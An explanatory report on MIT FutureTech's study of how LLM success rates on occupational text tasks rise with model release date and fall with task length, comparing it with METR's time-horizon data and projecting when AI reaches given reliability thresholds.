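# What MIT FutureTech's "rising tide" finding means for forecasting job disruption from AI

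## What the MIT FutureTech study measured and found

Forecasting the year in which artificial intelligence (AI) will start to disrupt an occupation, by leading employers to redesign the job or hire fewer people to do it, depends partly on how AI ability grows. If systems go from useless to excellent at some kind of work within a year or two, the people who do that work get little notice, whereas they can see the change coming if systems improve a little at nearly everything each year. MIT FutureTech, a group of computer scientists and economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to learn which pattern fits large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

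*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI ability rises gradually and across a broad range of tasks. Experienced workers graded AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Success rates climbed at a similar pace on short and long tasks. The researchers call this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which AI goes abruptly from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks. The first version came out in April 2026, and a revision with over three times as many evaluations followed on 21 July.

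METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had found crashing-wave surges on research and software tasks. In its 6 April announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech asked whether similar surges could blindside workers across the economy, and answered that they look like the exception. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, a news report on the April version, turned this into a claim about employment, that AI would change how people work but would not replace them en masse. The study contains no data on employment. The researchers measured only graded text, which is the first of several steps between AI's performance on a task and a lost job.

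### From tasks to jobs

The study's unit is the task, one of the activities that make up an occupation in the Labor Department's O*NET database. The database has 923 occupations with full data and more than 19,000 task statements, according to O*NET OnLine's overview. One statement from restaurant work is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." Another, which the researchers set in a hotel, is "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts." The study has results overall and for each job family, a group of occupations such as Legal or Management.

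Many earlier studies used these statements to estimate exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *GPTs are GPTs*. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 read descriptions of work and judged whether access to an LLM would cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality. By that test, and counting software that developers could build on top of the models, about 19% of US workers had at least half of their tasks exposed. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology or separate tools that help a worker from tools that replace one.

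People who later used the scores tended to drop those warnings. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced how the 2023 figures became a standard input to policy analysis, even though those figures record what one generation of models could do at one time. They also cite a replication that applied the same rubric with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold divergence in mean exposure, which suggests that the score depends heavily on which model assigns it. The MIT design avoids the worst of this problem because a model attempts the work and someone from the occupation marks the result, so nobody has to guess from a description whether the model could do it.

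A score of that kind measures capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and everything it needs. Adoption is a firm's decision to use the system for that task in its daily work. Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine has taken over its work. Suppose a model can split restaurant bills without error. A restaurant would still have to connect it to the till and the menu, and may decide that saving a few minutes a night isn't worth the trouble. Even if the restaurant adopts the model, it still needs waiters to carry the plates.

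Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, treats cost as the main barrier between AI capability and adoption. In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, written with Damian Saccocio, Thompson (2026) describes the group's earlier study of computer vision. Across about 1,000 visual tasks, automation made financial sense for only 23% of the wages employers paid. The 23% figure should not be applied to LLMs, which are cheaper to start using than custom vision systems. But in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, a conversation with Lorica (2026), Thompson still described adoption as lagging behind technical capability, with fixed costs favoring larger firms.

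### How the researchers ran the test

The team started with 18,786 task statements and had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only model could save a worker on each. They kept the 11,768 statements (62.6%) with an estimated saving above 10%. Eloundou and colleagues had required a saving of 50%, so this filter includes a much wider range of work. It still excludes surgery, hands-on repair and most other work that requires physical presence. The filter is itself a judgment of exposure made by a single model, and another model might have kept a different set.

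GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, then wrote six work scenarios for each task. Each scenario was about 150 words at most and written for an experienced worker. The researchers also used GPT-5 to check that each scenario represented a meaningful part of the task, called for an answer in text alone, and contained all the information needed to solve it. GPT-5 rewrote the scenarios that failed, up to ten times. The team dropped 232 tasks that still lacked enough valid scenarios, which left 11,536 tasks.

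In the restaurant task, the payment system goes down at 5:45 p.m. and a waiter must write three checks by hand for a party of five. Appetizers are half price before six, food and alcohol are taxed at different rates, and two of the checks share a plate of calamari. Raters estimated that this would take about five minutes. In one of the longer tasks, a training specialist at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees must design a nine-month program for future leaders, with selection criteria, a curriculum, a budget limit and a plan for measuring results. This would take a person about a week.

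The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, ranging from small, freely downloadable models such as Llama 2 7B to GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. All of them got the same prompt with default settings and could write at most 700 words. That cap hardly matters for the restaurant bill, but it matters a good deal for the leadership program, since a specialist who spent a week on it would probably hand over more than 700 words. Success on a "one-week task" therefore means that a rater accepted a short written answer to a problem that would take a person a week, which is a weaker achievement than delivering a week's work.

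The study recruited graders through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. They had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation whose tasks they graded. Each grader chose a task from a list for that occupation, read a scenario, and checked that it was understandable, realistic and representative of the task. Scenarios that failed this check were replaced. The grader then scored answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. The study measured task duration by asking graders how long a person would need, and the median was 2.75 hours. By July, about 12,000 people had supplied 60,845 evaluations of 6,648 tasks.

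Scores ran from 1 to 9, according to how a hypothetical manager would receive the answer:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful; needs substantial to complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after major, moderate or minor edits |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Usable without edits, average quality |
| 9 | Usable without edits, superior quality |

The researchers count a 7 or better as a success, and the success rate is the share of outputs that reach it.

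In one graded answer, a model charged $6 for each half plate of calamari, when $6 was the discounted price of the whole plate, and so billed the first two guests $63.08 instead of $59.84. The grader noted factual errors. On the hotel task, which capped the weekend's staffing at 760 hours, a weak answer claimed to meet the cap without showing the hours, while a strong one listed every shift and reached a total of 514. Someone who knows the work can catch failures like these in a few minutes of reading. Errors that appear only when somebody acts on the answer are harder to catch this way, and a grader who misses one records the answer as a success.

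### What the graders found

Across all 41 models, 60% of outputs were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were of at least average quality and 27% were superior. By subtraction (own calculation), about 10% of outputs scored exactly 7, the minimum to pass, so most passing outputs scored higher.

The 60% figure pools models from 2023 with models from 2025, so it doesn't describe any particular system. To measure change over time, Mertens and colleagues look at frontier models, the most capable ones available in each quarter. They estimate that on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, these models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. In *How will AI automation hit*, MIT Sloan's summary of the revised study, Murray reports that the share of failures halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and that success falls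 by only six or seven percentage points when a task takes ten times as long. This shallow slope is why the pattern is called a rising tide.

Thompson points out that the average for the most capable models, which get two-thirds of outputs right, could reflect two different situations. AI might handle some tasks well every time and others badly, or it might succeed at any given task only some of the time. A firm would much prefer the first, since it could hand over the reliable tasks and keep the rest. The data can't show which is true of a particular task. The design calls for two scenarios per task and five answers to each, so a single task receives about ten marks, spread across models of very different ages and sizes. The study therefore doesn't give a dependable estimate of how well AI performs a specific duty in a given occupation.

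The estimates for job families rest on more data. In the revised July version, the success rate runs from 49.8% for Legal to 69.0% for Installation, Maintenance and Repair (Murray gives "more than 70%" for the latter). The filter kept only tasks that consist at least partly of text, so the sample includes mechanics' tasks such as documentation or troubleshooting instructions, but not the repair itself. A lawyer's work is mostly text, so the figure for Legal probably covers much more of the job. These two figures therefore don't show that mechanics are closer to losing their jobs than lawyers are.

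The researchers also project that, if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, frontier models will complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and algorithmic progress may both slow. The sample includes no model released after August 2025, so even the study's values for 2026 are extrapolations.

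### The April and July versions

Much of the public discussion still uses the April figures, which differ from the July ones in ways that are easy to misread.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Tasks evaluated | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Outputs at least minimally sufficient, all models | 60% | 60% |
| Frontier models, 2024-Q2 to 2025-Q3 | about 50% to 65% on tasks of 3–4 hours | about 60% to over 70% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
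| Projected success on most text-based tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |
| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Task-length doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |

The biggest change is in the last row, where the doubling time drops sharply from 3.8 to 2.7. This is the number of months until newer models achieve the same success rate on tasks twice as long. When success barely depends on task length, a small general improvement carries a given success rate over to much longer tasks, which makes the doubling time very short. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates directly, and by that measure progress is only somewhat faster in the revision, as the modest change in the halving time shows. The two projections have different end years, so the higher range for 2030 isn't by itself a more optimistic forecast than the range for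 2029.

The figures for job families moved toward the middle, with Legal rising from 46.8% to 49.8% and Installation, Maintenance and Repair falling from 72.5% to 69.0%. The April figure for repair came from only 120 evaluations, or about two dozen graders at five each, and extreme values from samples that small often move toward the average as more data come in.

The overall success rate and the shallow slope both survived the revision. This is some evidence that they are not due to chance, since a chance pattern in 17,000 evaluations would probably have weakened in 60,000. But the July version uses the same models, method of generating scenarios and scoring scale, so any fault in the design would appear in both versions. The survey also covers only 6,648 of the 11,536 tasks that the team prepared, or about 58% (own calculation), and the title still calls the findings preliminary.

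### What the design leaves out

Every scenario had to be self-contained, which excluded much of ordinary office work. The models did not open files, use software, or go back and forth with a client who keeps changing the brief, and the study did not test physical work. Graders confirmed that the scenarios were realistic and representative, but they never saw work that doesn't fit into a paragraph of text. Eloundou and colleagues had raised a deeper form of this doubt about their own scores. If an occupation depends on tacit skills as well as its listed tasks, then measuring those tasks separately will give inaccurate results for the occupation, however carefully someone grades them.

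The quality of the grading is harder to assess. The team excluded and replaced about 43% of the data it collected, for reasons including failed attention checks, near-identical scores for every answer, implausible time estimates and contradictory responses. This probably reflects both the team's rigor and the unreliability of paid online graders. Two comparisons offer some reassurance about the remaining data. The relationship between success and task length was almost the same for graders who passed all four attention checks as for those who failed one. The researchers could also verify work histories directly for some occupations, and those participants answered much like the others.

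Mertens and colleagues also warned in the April version that the sample probably over-represents occupations whose workers are easy to recruit for a survey. If occupations that are hard to survey are also hard to automate, which they consider plausible, the average success rate is too high. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy and a technology company funded the work. The researchers do not name the company, so readers can't tell whether it sells any of the 41 models.

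The study did not measure adoption. Mertens told Murray that nobody should read the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. The models received every relevant fact in the prompt, whereas a firm would have to find those facts, get permission to use them and enter them. It would also have to pay someone to work out which third of the answers were not good enough.

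## Gradual and abrupt progress: how the study tells them apart

Mertens and colleagues distinguish a rising tide from a crashing wave by the slope of the success-duration curve, which shows how the AI success rate changes as tasks take people longer. If the slope is shallow, AI does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, and an improvement raises success rates across all of them. If it is steep, AI nearly always succeeds below a certain length and nearly always fails above it, so an improvement mainly affects tasks close to that length. The researchers treat the two patterns as ends of a continuum and set no cutoff between them.

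### The slope

The researchers fit this equation to the graded outputs:

Pr(success) = Λ(α + β · log₁₀ T)

T is the task duration, and log₁₀ T rises by one each time the duration grows tenfold. The constant α sets the height of the curve. The slope β is the change in the bracketed sum for each tenfold increase in duration. That sum is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the function Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability.

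In the July data, β is −0.27. A success rate of 60% (log-odds of 0.405) therefore falls to 53.4% (log-odds of 0.135) when the task is ten times as long, a loss of 6.6 percentage points. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data on software and research tasks and obtained a β of −1.08. From the same starting point, that slope lowers the success rate to about 34%, a loss of 26 points (own calculation).

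With METR's slope, success falls from 90% to 10% as task length increases from ten seconds to about 33 hours. With the MIT slope, the same fall would require an increase from ten seconds to several billion years (own calculation). Within any realistic range of durations, the MIT curve is close to a gently sloping straight line.

### Flat, gradual and broad

The slope describes how success varies across durations at a given level of AI ability. It doesn't measure how fast AI improves. A flat curve could leap upward in a month, and a steep one could creep along for decades. To measure change over time, Mertens and colleagues add a term for each model's release date:

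Pr(success) = Λ(α + δR + β · log₁₀ T)

Here R is the release date in years and δ is the yearly gain in log-odds. For frontier models δ is 0.41, which raises a 60% success rate on a task to about 69% in a year (own calculation). This yearly gain is the evidence that progress is gradual, which is separate from the evidence that the curve is flat.

The doubling time depends on β divided by δ, which is why it is so short when the curve is flat.

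Progress could also be gradual on average without being broad, because an average curve can hide steep ones for particular jobs. In the April version, the slope was clearly negative in 6 of 22 job families, ranging from −0.25 for Computer and Mathematical to −0.93 for Personal Care and Service, which is nearly as steep as METR's. In the other 16, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero, in some cases perhaps only because they had too little data. Installation, Maintenance and Repair had an estimated slope of −0.13 with a standard error of 0.58, so its 95% confidence interval includes −1.08 (own calculation). The April data therefore support a flat curve for work as a whole much better than for each kind of work.

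### Larger models and newer models

Mertens and colleagues also compare models by size and release date. Large models, with over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), do better than smaller ones, and models released since the start of 2025 do better than older ones. Only the advantage of large models shrinks as tasks get longer.

| Task duration | Gain from large over small models | Gain from new over old models |
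|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 points | 8 points |
| 1 hour | 9 points | 9 points |
| 40 hours | 6 points | 9 points |

These figures are this report's own calculations from the July coefficients. On a graph, greater model size rotates the curve, raising its left end more than its right, while a later release date shifts the whole curve up evenly. The difference remains when the researchers put size and release date into the same regression, so it isn't just because the large models in the sample are newer.

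The researchers suggest that a long task requires a model to combine many short steps, and that learning to combine them may take additional training. A bigger model would then be better at each step without improving as much at combining them. Release date also reflects everything else developers changed in the meantime, probably including more training of that kind, which would explain why newer models improve on tasks of all lengths. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern may come from differences in how small and large models were released.

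The curve gets only slightly steeper with model size, from a slope of −0.23 for small models to −0.32 for large ones, so size alone does not bring it anywhere near METR's curve.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software and research for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it takes eight hours.

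Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the average time of those who succeeded as the task's duration. AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. The researchers fitted a logistic curve for each model, like the one in the MIT study, and read off the duration at which the predicted success rate crossed 50%. This horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

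These curves are steep. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), points out that the best model in METR's original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. So its success rate fell 30 percentage points when tasks became four times as long. On the MIT curve, tasks would have to become more than 100,000 times as long to produce the same drop (own calculation).

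According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person can do in two hours, since the tasks are nearly all technical and much tidier than ordinary work. The human baseline is a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. In a January 2026 note, one of METR's main authors says the estimates are also imprecise. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The same author still stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months.

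Critics think even this is too generous. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of the tasks take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed about three people per task, recruited them largely through its own staff's contacts and paid them by the hour. He also notes that no model's success rate exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks. But Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

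The objections cast more doubt on the horizon estimated for any one model than on the difference in slopes. For instance, Witkin suspects that real experts would finish the long tasks much faster than METR measured. Success would then fall by the same amount over a narrower range of durations, so the true slope would be steeper than the measured one.

METR's data also show how much the word "crashing" depends on the speed of progress. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that individual models in its suite lose about 0.6 log-odds of success each time task length doubles. If the time horizon doubles every four to seven months, a task of fixed length would gain 1.0 to 1.8 log-odds a year, compared with 0.41 in the MIT study. Even at that faster pace, its success rate would still take roughly two and a half to four years to rise from 10% to 90% (own calculation).

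### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues consider several reasons for the gap between −0.27 and −1.08. Differences in task length seem to explain little of it. Unlike the MIT sample, METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that nearly every recent model gets right, but when the researchers removed METR's shortest tasks, its slope only moved from −1.08 to −0.99. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* who reran METR's data with a straight-line fit also found that the slope barely changed.

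Errors in the reported durations are a more serious possibility. METR mostly timed people doing the work, whereas the MIT graders estimated how long it would take. Random errors in duration flatten a curve, because they put some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting from a true slope of −1.08 and adding more and more random error to the durations. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large. With an error of that size, a two-hour task would appear to take about 22 minutes or 11 hours.

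The disagreement about duration does seem too large for people who know the job, though large disagreements do occur. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers to fix the same problems in METR's code. If that gap were the same for every task, it would only shift the curve sideways. But it would flatten the curve if some graders imagined an expert doing the work and others imagined a beginner.

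The simulation also leaves out scoring errors. If graders sometimes accept bad answers and reject good ones, measured success rates at every duration move toward the middle. Scoring errors alone would have to affect about 37% of outputs to flatten METR's slope to MIT's (own calculation, assuming equal errors in both directions), which is hard to believe. A moderate amount of both kinds of error could still explain much of the gap.

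Pooling weak and strong models does not explain the flat slope in the MIT data, because Mertens and colleagues did not find that individual models had systematically steeper curves. In METR's data, by contrast, a single curve fitted to all models is much flatter than the curves for individual models. The individual-model slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling equals about 2.0 per tenfold increase, nearly twice the pooled figure of 1.08 (own calculation). Comparing individual models therefore widens the gap between the two studies.

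The remaining explanation is the kind of task, which the researchers consider potentially more important. In their simple model, success falls steeply with duration if longer tasks contain longer chains of dependent steps, where one fatal mistake ruins the result. It falls slowly if longer tasks just have more parts and a weak part doesn't spoil the others. Debugging software is like the first case, since each fix may expose another fault. A training program for future leaders is closer to the second, since a grader may well accept it even if the section on budgeting is mediocre.

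Subject matter can't fully explain the difference, because the April slope was only −0.25 in the MIT study's own Computer and Mathematical family. The form of the test probably matters more. METR's agents had to produce something that worked, and a program checked it. The MIT models only had to write a short answer that satisfied a reader, even for a week-long task. If so, part of the flatness comes from the study's design and would not carry over to AI agents that have to finish the job.

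### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

Even if the measured slope is accurate, it supports a rising tide only if task duration is a reasonable measure of difficulty. In the MIT data, duration predicts outcomes very weakly. The pseudo R² is about 0.005. It measures how much better the curve fits the outcomes than a constant 60% would, with 0 meaning no improvement.

Low values are normal when each outcome is either a success or a failure, so this figure isn't comparable to METR's R² of 0.83, which describes averages over many models and attempts. When Mertens and colleagues average outcomes within 10 groups of tasks of similar duration, their R² is 0.91, and with 100 groups it is 0.37. Averaging removes the relevant differences, which are those between tasks of the same length. A slope as steep as METR's would have given a pseudo R² of roughly 0.08 in the same data (own calculation, using the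 published spread of durations). With either slope, nearly all the variation in success comes from something other than duration.

METR doesn't calculate time horizons for a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) if most models lose less than 0.25 log-odds per doubling of task length, because the link between human time and success is too weak. The MIT slope of −0.27 per tenfold increase is a loss of about 0.08 per doubling (own calculation), a third of that cutoff. On one benchmark that METR excluded, which consists of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. The small drop is better explained by length being the wrong measure of difficulty for videos than by AI learning to understand all videos gradually. Length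 could also be the wrong measure of difficulty for much office work.

If so, progress could be abrupt even when the curve is flat. In an invented example, there are 40 kinds of work, each including both short and long tasks. Every quarter, AI goes from total failure to total success on one kind, in an order unrelated to duration. The average success rate rises by 2.5 points a quarter, or ten points a year, which is close to what the MIT study finds. The success-duration curve stays flat and moves up in parallel. Yet for people who do any one of those kinds of work, the change takes three months.

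Some evidence suggests that individual tasks behave partly like this. On METR tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. An average near 50% can therefore include many tasks near 0% or 100%. The MIT study has too few answers per task to show whether its tasks follow the same pattern.

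The researchers' best evidence for gradual progress is that gains are similar however they divide the data. When they let the slope relating task length to success vary with model release date, it did not change significantly, so long and short tasks improved together. They also compared old and new models on tasks that both had attempted, and the gains were similar across most job families. If AI were mastering one field at a time, some families should have improved sharply while others did not improve at all.

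This is good evidence against a wave that hits all legal work or all office administration at once, but much weaker evidence about smaller groups of tasks. A job family contains hundreds of tasks, and AI could abruptly get better at a dozen of them without moving the family's average much. The invented example above would easily pass the duration test, and it would also pass the job-family test if each family contained a mixture of the 40 kinds.

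The curves published so far are compatible with either gradual or abrupt progress on individual tasks. Retesting the same tasks on successive models would settle the question. The MIT team already has thousands of scenarios, and it could give a few hundred of them to each new frontier model several times, with graders who don't know which model wrote the answer. If progress on individual tasks is gradual, success rates on most scenarios will rise through the middle of the range, perhaps from 50% to 60% to 70%. If it is abrupt, most success rates will be near 0% or 100%, and the share near 100% will grow with successive models.

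### FrontierMath Tier 4

Among recent results, those in mathematics are the hardest to reconcile with the view that progress is gradual. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

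The last score is for a revised version of the set, so it isn't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems. That access doesn't seem to explain the earlier progress, since GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see (55%) than on the others (25%). Taken at face value, the rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months is a gain of about 5.7 log-odds a year, about 14 times the MIT rate (own calculation).

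Nobody can say whether this was a crashing wave by the study's formal definition, because that requires a slope against human working time and the published scores aren't broken down that way. It clearly was one in the ordinary sense, since a narrow group of tasks went from near failure to near certainty. The pattern looks even steeper when tasks are compared by difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Models had nearly finished Tier 4 but had barely begun to solve this harder set, although the two differ in more than difficulty because the Erdős set also demands a proof that a computer can check.

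Not every problem switched cleanly from failure to success. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same (own calculation from Epoch AI's totals). Some problems evidently go through a period when a model solves them only some of the time, as a gradual view would predict, although in this case the period was short.

It is uncertain whether occupations contain groups of tasks like this. Benchmark problems are an unusual selection because, according to METR's January note, developers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which makes a rapid rise likely. The MIT tasks come from descriptions of existing jobs, so they include plenty of work that AI could already do in 2023 and should show fewer sudden jumps.

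But some of what made Tier 4 vulnerable also exists in ordinary work. The METR author notes that anything a program can grade can become training material for AI. Programs can grade reconciling two sets of accounts, finding a software fault or working out a tax bill, but not calming an angry customer. The evidence is too weak to support even a guess about when a jump might happen, but checkable tasks are the most likely place for one, and it would barely change the MIT averages. If 2% of all tasks went from 5% to 97% success in a year, the overall average would rise by less than two percentage points (own calculation).

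## Predicting when AI reaches a required success rate

The average trend in the MIT data is regular enough to extend into the future, though nobody yet knows whether AI improves at single tasks smoothly or in jumps. To predict a date from the trend, a forecaster has to choose a required success rate, the rate AI must reach before a particular user can rely on its output unchecked. That rate depends largely on how serious the consequences of errors would be. The predicted date is when the fitted trend reaches that rate.

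### The equation

For frontier models, Mertens and colleagues estimate the following relationship from 31,596 graded answers:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 · log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 · (years since January 2023)

The slope of −0.308 is slightly steeper than the −0.27 for all 41 models. The median task takes 2.75 hours (165 minutes), and log₁₀ of 165 is 2.217. On 1 April 2024, 1.25 years after the starting date, the equation gives log-odds of 0.438 − 0.683 + 0.514 = 0.269, or a success rate of 56.7%. This is almost identical to the 56.6% the study reports for this task in the second quarter of 2024.

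Solving for the year at which AI reaches the required success rate gives the crossing date. A rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.386, which AI reaches on the median task 3.97 years after January 2023, in December 2026. The table repeats this calculation for other success rates and for the shortest and longest tasks the study covers well (own calculations).

| Required success rate | 6-minute task | 2.75-hour task | 5-day task |
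|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | November 2025 | December 2026 | March 2028 |
| 90% | November 2027 | December 2028 | March 2030 |
| 95% | September 2029 | October 2030 | December 2031 |
| 99% | September 2033 | October 2034 | January 2036 |

The published success rate for five-day tasks fits the equation only if a day means 24 hours, so a five-day task is 120 hours of work, or three 40-hour weeks.

The required success rate affects the predicted date far more than the length of the task does. A user who can accept one bad answer in five (80% success) can rely on AI for the median task at the end of 2026, but a user who can accept only one in a hundred (99%) has to wait almost eight years longer. Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of failures and takes about two years. Going from 90% to 95% halves them again and takes nearly as long, even though the gain in percentage points is half as large.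 Going from 95% to 99% requires more than two further halvings.

The dates also depend on what counts as success. They assume that an answer only has to be just usable without edits, a score of 7 out of 9. Mertens and colleagues project that AI will meet that standard 88–97% of the time in 2030, compared with 85–96% for work of average quality and 78–91% for superior work. They expect near-perfect success at average quality by about 2035. AI could therefore become "95% reliable" years later for someone who needs superior work than for someone who needs work that is just usable.

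### Slow gains, crowded dates

AI reaches the same success rate on a task ten times as long only about nine months later (0.308 / 0.411 = 0.75 years). The longest tasks in the table are 1,200 times as long as the shortest, yet AI reaches that rate on them only about 2.3 years later. Without the shortest and longest tenths of the sample, tasks range from 30 minutes to 25 hours, and AI reaches 80% success on all of them between late May 2026 and early September 2027.

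This happens even though progress on each task is slow. A task's success rate takes 6.7 years to climb from 20% to 80% and never rises more than about ten percentage points in a year. But tasks of different lengths start at similar success rates and rise together, so they reach any given threshold at similar times. Success rates will therefore rise gradually, while the number of tasks above 80% will go from almost none to almost all in two or three years.

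Suppose instead that the curve were steep, with a slope of −1.08, the figure for METR's software and research tasks, and that the length of task AI can handle doubled every four months. That doubling time is close to recent estimates for METR's data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised their doubling times from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The success rate on a single task would then rise from 20% to 80% in about 2.8 years. A task ten times as long would reach any given success rate 13 months later, and five-day tasks would reach it 3.4 years after six-minute tasks (own calculations). The success rate on each task would rise faster, but tasks of different lengths would reach the required rate at dates further apart.

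The pace of progress doesn't affect how much these transitions overlap. If AI improved twice as fast, the climb from 20% to 80% and the wait between short tasks and long ones would both take half as long. The ratio between them depends only on the slope of the curve. On the MIT curve, the climb lasts nine times as long as the wait for a tenfold longer task, compared with about 2.6 times on the steep curve. A flat curve therefore means that tasks of nearly all lengths are in transition at once.

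These results are averages over tasks of the same length, and individual tasks must vary more than the averages do. The differences between job families already suggest this. The gap between repair workers' text tasks (69.0%) and legal tasks (49.8%) would take about two years to close at the trend rate (own calculation). That gap is nearly as large as the whole effect of task length. In a hypothetical example, if AI now succeeds 90% of the time on one two-hour task and 50% of the time on another, the dates when it reaches the required success rate on each are more than five years apart.

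METR's data suggest that such differences are common. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated attempts by the same AI system at the same task. The attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt succeeded independently at the rate METR's curve predicts. If office work is similar, AI passed the required success rate for some two-hour tasks long ago and won't reach it for others until well after the date in the table. The average dates are close together, which is a reason to expect AI to become usable for many tasks in the same few years, but we can't tell from them which tasks.

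### Halving times and doubling times

The study's halving time for failures (2.2 to 2.8 years) and its doubling time for task length (2.7 months) suggest very different speeds of progress, but both come from the same equation. Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.093, and frontier models gain that much in 2.7 months. Over a year, they can therefore reach the same success rate on tasks more than 20 times as long, while their success rate on a task of fixed length might rise only from 70% to 78% (own calculation).

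Mertens and colleagues prefer the halving time because a flatter curve shortens the doubling time even when AI is improving no faster at any task. If the slope were half as steep and the yearly gain stayed the same, the doubling time would fall to about 1.4 months.

Comparing the MIT and METR figures by doubling time alone can be misleading. AI appears to be improving faster on the MIT tasks, where the doubling time is 2.7 months, than on METR's, where it is about four. But each doubling on METR's steeper curve adds 0.33 log-odds, so a four-month doubling time adds almost 1.0 log-odds a year, more than twice the MIT figure of 0.41.

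The same problem arises inside the study. Mertens and colleagues describe progress as even faster at higher quality levels, and the doubling time does fall to 1.6 months for superior work. But the failure rate for superior work takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, longer than at the basic standard, so the doubling time would badly mislead an employer waiting for work of that quality.

In this equation, the time it takes AI's failure rate to halve isn't constant. It is about 1.7 years divided by the success rate, so it is 2.8 years when AI succeeds 60% of the time, 2.2 years at 75% and close to 1.7 years near 100% (own calculation). The published range of halving times describes the period the study observed. Applying it unchanged to the climb from 80% to 99% would give 9.5 to 12 years instead of the equation's 7.8.

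### How far the trend can stretch

In August 2025, when the sample ends, the fitted success rates ranged from about 58% for five-day tasks to 78% for six-minute tasks (own calculation). Predicting when the median task will reach 80% therefore requires only modest extrapolation. Predicting dates for 90% and above requires more, because the rates were not close to 90% for tasks of any length.

Sampling error is the smallest source of doubt. The yearly gain of 0.411 has a standard error of 0.020. With the August 2025 success rate held fixed, moving the gain to either end of its 95% confidence interval shifts the date when the median task reaches 80% success by less than two months, and the date when it reaches 99% by 10 to 12 months (own calculation). The standard error accounts for differences between graders, but not for the chance that the models released in those years were unusually good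 or bad.

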